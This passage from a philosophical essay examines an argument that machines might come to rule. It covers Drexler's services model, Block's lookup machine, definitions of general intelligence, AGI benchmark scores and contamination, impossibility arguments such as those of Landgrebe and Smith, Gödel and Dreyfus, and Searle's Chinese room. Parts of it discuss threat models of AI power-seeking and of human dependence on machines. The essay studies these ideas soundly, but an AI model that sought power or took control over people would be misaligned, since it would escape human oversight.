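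Drexler would agree. He describes general intelligence as "an open-ended ability to develop novel capabilities", and his set of services includes developing new services. In his subtitle, he calls the whole set a form of general intelligence. But he denies that any one machine in the set has to be general, or that the set has to behave like a single agent.

### General abilities without a general agent

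Step 4 says that the machines would seek power or that people would give it to them. Whether the set would behave like a single agent matters to this step because seeking power requires an aim that the power would serve. A translation system whose task ends with each text has no obvious use for power, and it is unclear what use a set of such systems would have for it.

Many writers on AI safety have nevertheless assumed that a system made up of very capable machines would act as one agent with one goal, partly because of a theorem in decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions will act as if it were maximising the expected value of some "utility function", a rule that gives every outcome a number. A highly capable machine would presumably choose consistently, so the theorem can seem to imply that the machine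 would push the whole world towards whatever outcome its function ranks highest.

Drexler replies that the conditions are easy to satisfy. A machine that never does anything satisfies them. So does one that acts only once, because a single choice can't conflict with another. A translator can be perfectly rational in this sense by maximising the quality of each translation, even if nothing that happens after the text is finished affects its score.

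A group of rational agents is not itself a rational agent. There is no standard way to combine their utilities into one function, and game theory has many cases in which rational players reach an outcome when all of them would prefer another. Drexler points out that a client may want the machines to disagree. One service can propose a plan and another can look for faults in it, and the client can use either one alone or go to a competitor of both. Anyone who calls all these services one agent is assuming that the client doesn't have these choices.

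These arguments show that a general set of machines need not be a single agent, but Drexler acknowledges that it could still become one. People could combine services into a unified agent. He also takes seriously the danger that agent-like behaviour might emerge without anyone intending it, since evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler cognitive systems. Some owners would also have a motive to build a unified agent, such as a person who wants a machine with the open-ended aim of making as much money as possible by any means it can find.

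Developers now train broad models and put each one to many uses, whereas many readers of Drexler's report pictured engineers training a separate system for each task. Anthropic's Fable models, for example, have attempted both freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and the research planning that Epoch AI's staff do. This doesn't refute Drexler, who allowed for broad services, and two copies of a model working on two bounded tasks can still be separate services. But he relies on diversity and competition among services to keep them in check, and that safeguard is weaker when one copy reviews another's work, because both may well have the same blind spots.

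So a set of machines could do all human work, and be general as a whole, without containing anything that seeks power. That would be a serious problem for the mind route but would barely affect the dependence route. If a government left tax assessments to one service and hospital admissions to another, the population could become dependent on both even if the two services had no common purpose.

### Performance that comes from somewhere else

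Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, attacked the link between performance and intelligence more directly. He imagined a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. A very large team of programmers first lists every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's lines make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because a person can type only so many strings in an hour. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

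The machine would give sensible answers to anything, yet Block judges that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so any brilliance in the man's games comes from the grandmasters.

Block then extends the case from conversation to behaviour in general. He argues that an intelligent being's senses could deliver only a finite number of distinguishable inputs in a finite time. Programmers could in principle list every possible sequence of inputs with a suitable action for each, and a robot that followed the list would have every behavioural capacity a person has. Such a robot could presumably hold any job. If Block is right that it would not be intelligent, doing all human work requires no intelligence of any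 kind.

The obvious objection to Block's machine is that it would be too large to build. He considers an estimate on which an hour's conversation of 100 sentences gives 10^1500 possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is testing a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair answer for his purpose, but no one will build his machine, and step 2 is part of an argument about machines that people may really build.

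He suggests that the programmers could shrink the list by using a vocabulary of 850 words, storing the shared openings of conversations only once, and letting the machine lose track of the conversation now and then, as people do. He concedes that such tricks only postpone the explosion. He quotes the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who thought that the task of intelligence was to avert this kind of explosion. A machine of realistic size that did all human work would have to replace most of the list with rules that apply to many cases, including cases its builders never considered.

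The problem of new tasks also arises when Block considers someone asking the machine about the latest events in the Middle East. A list recorded last year would have no suitable answer. Block says the programmers could make the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years, or reprogram it from time to time. Neither solution would let the machine do all human work. It could not do an accountant's job without knowing the last 25 years of tax law, and people would still have to do the reprogramming. The programmers could avoid reprogramming it only by listing the right response to every future discovery in advance, which would require them to make the discoveries themselves.

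Philosophers also dispute Block's explanation of why the machine lacks intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to his article, attributes the lack to the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than, as Block does, to its internal processes. If the reply is right, performance is still a good guide to intelligence, provided people judge it by the right features.

Even if Block is right, his argument weakens step 2 less than step 3. His robot, if it could exist, would be able to do whatever a person can do, and general intelligence as an ability requires no more than that. By "intelligence" Block means something like the possession of thought or reason, so his example is a reason to be wary of inferring that a machine has a mind from the work it has done.

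### Skill and the speed of learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, separates performance from intelligence without relying on impossible machines. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Skill is the output of this process. With unlimited built-in knowledge or practice, a system could become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still be almost unable to handle a new one.

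Drexler observes that people use the word "intelligent" in two ways, calling a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. If an injury stopped a brilliant scientist from forming new long-term memories, her colleagues would still recognise her intelligence when she solved a problem. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that the whole of this broad idea reduces to it.

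On Chollet's definition, machines could do every existing job and have very little intelligence. But step 1 requires machines to do all work better than people, including new jobs, which a person can often learn in a few weeks. If a machine needed a year to learn a new job, people would be better at it for most of that year, and machines wouldn't be doing all the work. To keep satisfying step 1 as new jobs appear, machines would have to learn them about as fast as people do.

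But machines could learn quickly without learning efficiently. Ten thousand copies of a machine could practise a new job for one week, and their developer could combine what they had learned into a single upgrade. The machines would have learned the job in as little time as a person, but they would have used about 190 years of practice, which counts heavily against them on Chollet's measure. Machines could therefore keep up with every change in human work through the quantity of their experience. They would be general in what they could learn to do, but not very intelligent by Chollet's standard.

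The philosopher Luciano Floridi sounds as if he flatly denies step 2. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* he writes that machines seem to be getting much better at human jobs, "yet true AI is utterly implausible". His examples of true AI come from films, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Samantha in *Her*, and he contrasts them with Siri and his robot vacuum cleaner. He thinks both believers and disbelievers in true AI are mistaken, and he mocks them as two rival churches.

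Floridi cites Tay as an example of the real state of AI. Microsoft put the chatbot on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it after 16 hours because users had taught it to praise Hitler. He says it worked no better than kitchen paper, soaking up whatever people sent it. Tay conversed poorly compared with chatbots from only a few years later, so its failure is weak evidence of what machines can do now.

Floridi's broader combination of views is coherent if machines do only particular jobs. A machine can read X-rays better than every human and still be nothing like HAL. But machines that did *all* jobs, including preparing machines for new ones, would have general abilities whether or not Floridi called them true AI. He could still disagree with step 3 by saying that something was missing, since HAL has a personality and apparently wishes of its own, and broad ability doesn't provide either.

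### Putting a number on generality

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In words, intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They picture the agent and its environment exchanging signals. The agent sends actions, and the environment sends back observations and rewards. The score of an agent π is

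$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in the environment μ. K is the complexity of that environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth.

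The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone expects 10 to come next, although a polynomial exists that gives the same four numbers followed by 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will collect more reward in the environments with the largest weights.

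IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure. It earns a high reward in chess, a complicated environment with a tiny weight, and almost none in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one.

A fixed set of machines that did every existing job would probably score little better than Deep Blue. Describing a hospital ward or a law court would take an immensely long program, so all human jobs together would carry almost no weight. The set would score well only if it could also pick up simple unfamiliar tasks, as it could if it included machines that built new systems. If each environment were instead weighted by the wages that people earn in it, the fixed set would get nearly full marks. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)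 explicitly rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind Legg and Hutter's weights. Legg and Hutter also acknowledge that no computer can calculate K in general, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses people as its standard instead of performance across all possible environments. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it adapts psychological tests designed for people, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Each of ten abilities is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum score of 100.

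| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and this has drawn most of the criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can be generally intelligent, however well it scores for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an ordinary average, so strength in one ability can offset the complete absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root,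 would give GPT-5 zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

The zero also matters for step 2, because a set of machines can learn even if none of its members does. Developers can collect experience from thousands of copies and release an improved version. Every machine in a fully automated economy might therefore fail the memory test while the machines as a group kept learning new jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", their term for AI that performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. They say some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

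ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is closer to Chollet's idea because it puts systems in unfamiliar interactive environments. People can solve all of them, and the best model at the time of release scored 0.5%. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that by September, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% with another harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. An employer wouldn't care whether the model or the harness was responsible for the result, but the distinction matters a great deal for measuring how well the model itself learns. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models.

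### Does it already exist?

OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, and the result renewed debate about whether AGI had arrived. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that AGI had arrived. The Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported in September 2026 that the psychologist Gary Marcus, who coauthored *A Definition of AGI*, disputed that Astra qualified.

Much of this dispute is about definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) proposes settling what a claim about AGI means before anyone tests it, and examines the ten-ability definition as one case. According to the paper, that definition has the advantage of fixing the abilities in advance, so nobody can declare success by picking the ones a system happens to be good at. But the paper finds that the definition measures coverage of many areas without requiring a system to transfer its skills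 to new conditions, and that it leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted. Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about AGI because they answer that last question differently.

Some of the disagreement is still factual. Current models handle a wide range of tasks and can often take on an unfamiliar one from written instructions, so they are not narrow in the way a chess program is. How reliably they do this across the range of things people do is an empirical question, and the evidence from paid work, including Epoch AI's trial of Astra, is much less favourable than the best test scores. If AGI requires human reliability across that range, the claim that it already exists is premature.

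Even if the enthusiasts are right and Astra is generally intelligent, that would not affect step 2, which is only the claim that machines doing all human work would have general intelligence. It would instead refute the reverse claim, that a generally intelligent machine could do all human work.

### Why a generally intelligent machine might not get the job

People are the clearest counterexample to that reverse claim, since nearly every adult is generally intelligent but none can do every job. Hendrycks and colleagues compare machines with one well-educated person, not with the combined expertise of all such people, so a machine with a perfect score might know no more about surgery than a well-read accountant does. It could study surgery, as the accountant could, but it couldn't work as a surgeon until it had.

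A machine that could do all human work would also need motor skill and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues leave these out of their ten abilities because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of the body. Physical work requires a lot of computation as well as hardware. Korinek and Suh give the example of walking on two legs over uneven ground, which people do without effort but which takes a machine a great deal of calculation.

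A machine may be able to do a task, but not reliably enough for a business to use it. A system that filled 300 prescriptions a day at a pharmacy and got 99% of them right would clearly have learned the task, and would do well in most examinations. But it would give three customers the wrong medicine each day. A capable machine may also be too expensive. Tests of ability don't usually measure how much computing power an answer took, but an employer will consider that cost if a person could do the work for less.

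Finally, the law or the public may refuse to let machines do some jobs. A machine might write better judgments than any judge and still have no power to sentence anyone, because the law gives that power to people. Korinek and Suh model an economy in which society keeps certain jobs for people even when machines could do them. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing after full automation becomes technically possible. They call them "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples, and elsewhere they mention lawmakers. Nostalgia may explain a preference for human priests, but it doesn't describe well the wish to keep human judges and lawmakers, whose decisions bind everyone else.

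## Arguments that machines can never match human intelligence

Most doubts about step 1 concern timing, but some philosophers and scientists argue that no machine will ever match human intelligence. If they are right, and if doing all human work takes general intelligence, machines will never do all human work, and the argument for machine rule fails at step 1.

To have this effect, a proof would have to rule out more than a copy of a human mind. Drexler's set of specialised services could be general as a whole even if no machine in it resembled a person, so a proof that computers can't duplicate a person wouldn't rule it out. Such a proof also wouldn't rule out machines that do nine tenths of the work. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, accepts Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's impossibility argument but rejects their conclusion that machines will never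 rule the world. He thinks technology's effects on people matter as much as its capabilities. For machines to rule through people's dependence on them, people need only prefer the machines' decisions to their own.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Smith is a philosopher. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book that first appeared in 2022, maintain that mathematics rules out an AI equal to human intelligence. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, extracts the premises from the book. In a shorter form, the argument is:

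1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can produce such a model of a complex system.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine with human-level intelligence.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI includes any AI that copes with the world's problems about as adequately as people do. A set of machines that did all human work would presumably qualify, so Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion about AGI would cover it.

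"Complex" is a technical term here. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features of complex systems, and a living body has all of them. Its parts change as cells die and are replaced. How the parts interact depends on what kind of part each one is, whereas Newton's physics needs only the mass and velocity of each body. All four basic forces of physics act in it together. Averaging over its possible states does not reveal which path it will take. Food keeps it from settling into equilibrium. Its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting, for example when air from a room enters the blood. Finally, small differences at the start can lead to large ones later, which mathematicians call chaos. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour engineers can predict from equations. A nuclear reactor is a logic system in normal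 operation but becomes a complex one if it gets out of control.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rely most on the feature about averages, which they call non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They use a gamble from Ole Peters to show how these averages can differ. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of these factors is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's wealth by 0.9, a fall of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, but the typical player has about 52 cents and only about one in seven has made money.

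This matters for machine learning because developers fit a model to past examples and then test it on more examples of the same kind. A good test score guarantees good performance later only if later cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never provides a fixed distribution. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a mostly sympathetic review of the book, Saba (2022) uses self-driving cars to illustrate the problem. Once there are many of them, their behaviour may change the rules of traffic, so that the data they were trained on no longer matches real traffic.

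The gamble also shows that mathematics can predict some non-ergodic systems, since a few lines of arithmetic predict how the players will fare. Landgrebe and Smith say that such a simple case does not generalise to real complex systems, so their argument must then depend on the changing distribution. A model is no longer guaranteed to work when the distribution changes, but it may still work. The same is true of people, since someone who learned to drive on country roads may or may not manage in a city.

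### Present mathematics and all possible mathematics

Landgrebe and Smith compare building AGI to building a perpetual motion machine. They say the obstacle is mathematical, and that better data or hardware would not remove it. They give the halting problem as an example. No program can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

The proof begins by supposing such a program exists. A programmer could then write a second program that reads the text of any program, uses the first to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program would stop if and only if it didn't stop. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

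Rapaport objects that the book contains no such proof about complex systems. He distinguishes the claim that no known method can model them from the claim that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith argue for the first claim in detail but only assert the second. They grant that mathematicians will find new types of model, but say that the advance AGI needs would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled out such an advance. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says that he and Landgrebe do not expect it to happen.

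Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, yet their descendants invented it. Saba is convinced that no known mathematics can describe the mind, but he is wary of saying "never."

Landgrebe and Smith reply that human mathematics can describe only regularities, probably because of human biology, so future mathematicians will have the same limit. In their 2026 paper, they write that they "do not think" the human mind can create the mathematics required, even with computers. They may be right, but this is an unproven conjecture about human ability.

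The same paper discusses the physicist David Deutsch's proposal that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith point out that this, too, is a conjecture, and that the simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure. But they don't claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had the equations and the starting state. They describe the obstacle as the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, which is close to Rapaport's verdict that they have shown at most a practical impossibility.

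### Matching an ability without modelling the brain

Even if nobody could ever model a brain, machines might match its abilities in some other way, which would make premise 2 false. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who observed that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers. AI researchers mostly want a machine that does the job, and few care whether it works as a brain does.

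Saba also questions premise 3. A programmer can write a program that changes its own behaviour as it runs, and the program will run even if nobody can model mathematically what it will do. So people can build things whose behaviour they can't predict. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer concludes from this that even if complexity doesn't prevent people from building intelligent machines, it may prevent them from proving that the machines are safe.

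Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another thing of the same kind. Forecasters cannot predict exactly which houses a hurricane now at sea will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, a computer that could not predict any actual person's choices might still have human-level intelligence. Simon compares such a computer to the SP-1200, a machine popular in 1980s music, which still produced music though it could not reproduce the fine variations in a human drummer's timing.

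Simon also argues that people cope with complex systems only in the sense of getting by with rules of thumb, not mastering them. Nobody can predict whether it will be raining on a given street at three o'clock a month from now, so people pack suntan lotion and an umbrella. Nobody has shown that a computer couldn't get by in the same way. Rapaport makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which Landgrebe and Smith say must be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and Rapaport thinks the important question is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents.

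Landgrebe and Smith deny that they require perfection, and they say that the argument about coping, as Simon states it, is not theirs. Their definitions partly support them, since Simon reports that they count a model as adequate if its errors don't matter for the purpose at hand. But the purpose in step 1 is to do people's work better than people do it, and people make many mistakes. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith still define intelligence partly by the brain's ability to respond well to processes that no mathematics can model. If brains can do this without a full model of their surroundings, then coping doesn't require one.

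Their argument from chaos has a similar weakness. Rapaport quotes their claim that any approximation of a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. This is a serious problem for a long forecast that is never checked, but a machine can check its surroundings again every second, as a driver does by watching the road.

They also reply that a computer does not become a complex system by producing output that resembles one's, and they give ChatGPT as an example. This may be a good reply to someone who thinks ChatGPT has a mind, but it matters much less to an employer, who pays for the output.

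The universal approximation theorem does not prove that human-level machines are possible, though some defenders of neural networks appeal to it. The theorem states that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith correctly answer that it doesn't provide a way to find the right network from a finite amount of data. It also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate. They accept, however, that the obstacle is not whether networks can represent such functions.

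### Language and unfamiliar situations

The book's claims about language are specific enough to test. According to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith held that mastery of language is necessary and sufficient for AGI. They thought no one could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. They expected failures such as answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question, or being persistently unable to understand a pun.

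ChatGPT appeared in the same year as the first edition. By 2023 Rapaport thought it arguably did respond appropriately over whole conversations, though without understanding them. In 2025 GPT-5 received full marks for reading and writing on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of ten abilities. Chatbots still make mistakes, so nobody has built one that responds well in every conversation. But the claim has failed as a forecast of what trained networks could do in practice.

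Landgrebe and Smith calculated that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy, so no training data could include them all. That would rule out Ned Block's hypothetical machine, which replies by looking up stored conversations. But a language model doesn't have to store every conversation, since it can apply patterns from its training data to new ones.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023) also argue, in *Why machines do not understand*, that language models capture only the patterns among symbols, and that meaning requires people with intentions. No benchmark result could refute this, because however well a model answered, they could say that it had only found more patterns. Searle likewise accepts that a machine could behave intelligently but denies that this would give it a mind. Even if they are right about meaning, it doesn't follow that a machine can't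 write a usable legal brief.

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith attribute much of the recent rise in benchmark scores to contamination, which occurs when test questions and answers get into the training data. For example, when researchers hid wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess what they were. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, after its staff found that several developers' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions. The staff also audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them.

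Landgrebe and Smith treat both findings as evidence that the scores were too high. The leaked solutions are evidence of that, but some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct programs, which makes scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that faulty benchmarks don't show machines to be incapable.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines "will not be able to cope" if evaluators hold back unfamiliar material and keep renewing it. ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar environments, comes fairly close to these conditions, and the best comparable score on it rose from almost nothing to more than 60% in six months. This is evidence against the prediction, but it is not decisive, because a small puzzle environment is far simpler than a hospital or a building site.

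Evidence from paid work supports these arguments better. Even the best agents still fail most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, though their success rate is rising quickly. If there is a mathematical limit on what machines can do, progress should level off at some point. It hasn't yet, but the scores are still too low to rule out a limit.

### The Gödel argument

An older impossibility argument starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements. For any consistent formal system that can handle simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement that is true if and only if the system cannot prove it. If the system proved the statement, the statement would be false. A consistent system therefore can't prove it, so it is true.

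Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has true statements it can't prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can see that such a statement is true. A computer that proves theorems works as a formal system does, so for any such computer there would be a truth that people can know and the computer can't prove. Lucas concluded that no computer could be equivalent to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument.

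The main weakness, as Simon notes, is the premise that people can always recognise that the statement is true. The reasoning above shows only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and a computer can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, people would have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows how to establish this for a system complicated enough to match everything a person can work out. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion without Gödel's theorem, but it also depends on an assumption of this kind. It concludes that some human being cannot be both computable and "sound" in a specific sense, so that person might be computable but unsound. Turing had already pointed out, in a passage that *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes, that intelligence doesn't require infallibility.

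Lucas and Penrose's argument doesn't imply that machines will always be poor mathematicians. A machine could solve every problem that mathematicians care about and still have a Gödel statement that it couldn't prove. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics on the ten-ability test are therefore consistent with the argument. The argument also has little bearing on step 1, since no job consists of recognising the Gödel statements of one's own mind.

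### Dreyfus on tacit skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that a computer cannot acquire human-like intelligence because it has no body, no childhood and no part in a culture. Much of what people know is skill that they can't write down as rules. Fjelland illustrates this with an example from Landgrebe and Smith. People know how long to pause in a conversation, but few could state the rule they follow. The right length differs between a memorial dinner and a cocktail party, and it changes if the other person looks at their phone.

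Russell and Norvig reply that Dreyfus's arguments apply to the AI of his time, which relied on rules that programmers wrote by hand. As Fjelland reports, they suggest that a better title for his book would have mentioned "rule-based systems without learning". A neural network can learn a skill from examples without anyone stating the rules. Language models have learned many unwritten conventions this way, although they have no body and no childhood. Fjelland still thinks Dreyfus was basically right, and that chatbots will always be unreliable because a computer is not in the world.

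Dreyfus's argument looks stronger for bodily skill, where machines have made less progress. The second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* adds the claim that nobody could ever supply a machine with training data for practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness. This seems too strong, because cameras and sensors can record how a plumber's hands move even if the plumber can't describe it. Such recordings may still leave out something essential, and only attempts to train robots on them will show whether they do.

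### Learning from data as an intractable problem

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published an argument that, unlike Landgrebe and Smith's, includes a formal proof. They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations, and who can use any learning method. She has to find a program, below a certain size, that matches human behavior at least slightly more often than chance would. The proof shows that a fast general method for solving this problem would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solutions. If that belief is correct, the time the engineer needs soon becomes impossibly long as the situations get more complicated.

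The main reply is that a problem can be intractable in general but manageable in the cases that matter. Rapaport makes this point in response to Landgrebe and Smith, using the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. No known method solves every version quickly, but people can solve some. Human behaviour is likewise one particular pattern with many regularities, and an engineer needs only a method that works for that pattern.

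No benchmark can refute the theorem, because a benchmark tests particular systems on particular cases. But language models already predict what people will write far better than chance, so human writing, at least at the lengths the models handle, is evidently not one of the hard cases. Other human behaviour might be, but to show that, van Rooij and her colleagues would need evidence about how people behave, which a proof about learning in general can't provide.

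## Does doing all human work require a mind?

Step 3 of the argument is that a generally intelligent machine has a mind. If machines one day did all human work and learned new jobs as they appeared, an employer could confirm this by looking at the work. Finding out whether the machines understood any of it, or experienced anything while doing it, would be much harder. Philosophers have argued for more than 40 years about whether good work is evidence of understanding or experience.

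Understanding, which is grasping what words and situations mean, may not go together with consciousness, which is having experiences such as pain or the taste of coffee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, someone could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog but understand no language. Searle's original argument is about understanding, and he later extended its conclusion to consciousness.

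### The Chinese room

Searle's main target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate it, readers will say no, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it contained general information about what happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers concluded that it literally understood the stories.

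Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room where people pass him three batches of Chinese writing. Unknown to him, the batches contain background information, a story about a hamburger and questions about the story. He has rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and passing other symbols back. Eventually, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those. With the Chinese, he does everything a computer does when it runs such rules as a program, and he still doesn't understand the story.

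Searle later put the argument in numbered form. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs are formal: they work on symbols by their shape alone (syntax).
2. Minds have contents: thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.
4. So running a program is neither the same thing as having a mind nor enough to produce one.
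5. Brains cause minds.
6. So anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's.
7. So an artificial brain would have to duplicate those powers, which it could not do just by running a program.
8. So human brains do not produce minds solely by running a program.

The room is meant to support premise 3. Without it, the argument is open to a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which recipes are purely formal, form is not enough to make anything crumbly, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The parody confuses a recipe on paper with a cook who is using it. A running computer, like the cook, is a physical thing with causes and effects, not just a list of symbols. Searle can reply that he is also a physical thing running the program, and he understands no Chinese. The dispute therefore depends on what, if anything,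 the room shows.

### Three replies

According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system does understand it. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. He adds that if a program between an input and an output were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since someone could describe digestion as information processing.

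This answer assumes that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. The philosopher David Cole rejected that assumption. If people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't describe Searle's height or his breakfast. If anyone understands these questions, it is someone else, whose memories and opinions come from the program. Searle's report that he understands nothing isn't evidence about that person. Cole's point exposes a gap in Searle's argument, but it doesn't show that the second person exists, because the answers could describe someone fictional, like a character in a novel.

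The robot reply is that the computer needs a body. With a camera for eyes, and with arms and legs, it could connect the word "hamburger" to hamburgers. Searle answers by moving the room inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he passes out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and has only more symbols to sort. He also points out that if the computer needs a body, then running a program isn't enough for understanding. The philosopher Jerry Fodor responded that a man in a robot's head may be the wrong link between symbols and the world, and that other links might work. He admitted that nobody knew what the right ones were.

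This exchange is the closest to step 3. Machines that did all human work would have to cook and serve hamburgers as well as answer questions about them, so at least some would have bodies. If Searle's answer fails, his argument might still apply to a chatbot but not to machines with bodies.

In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is answering the questions. Searle replaces the computer with a man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right Chinese answers come out, but Searle thinks it is obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. He thinks the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

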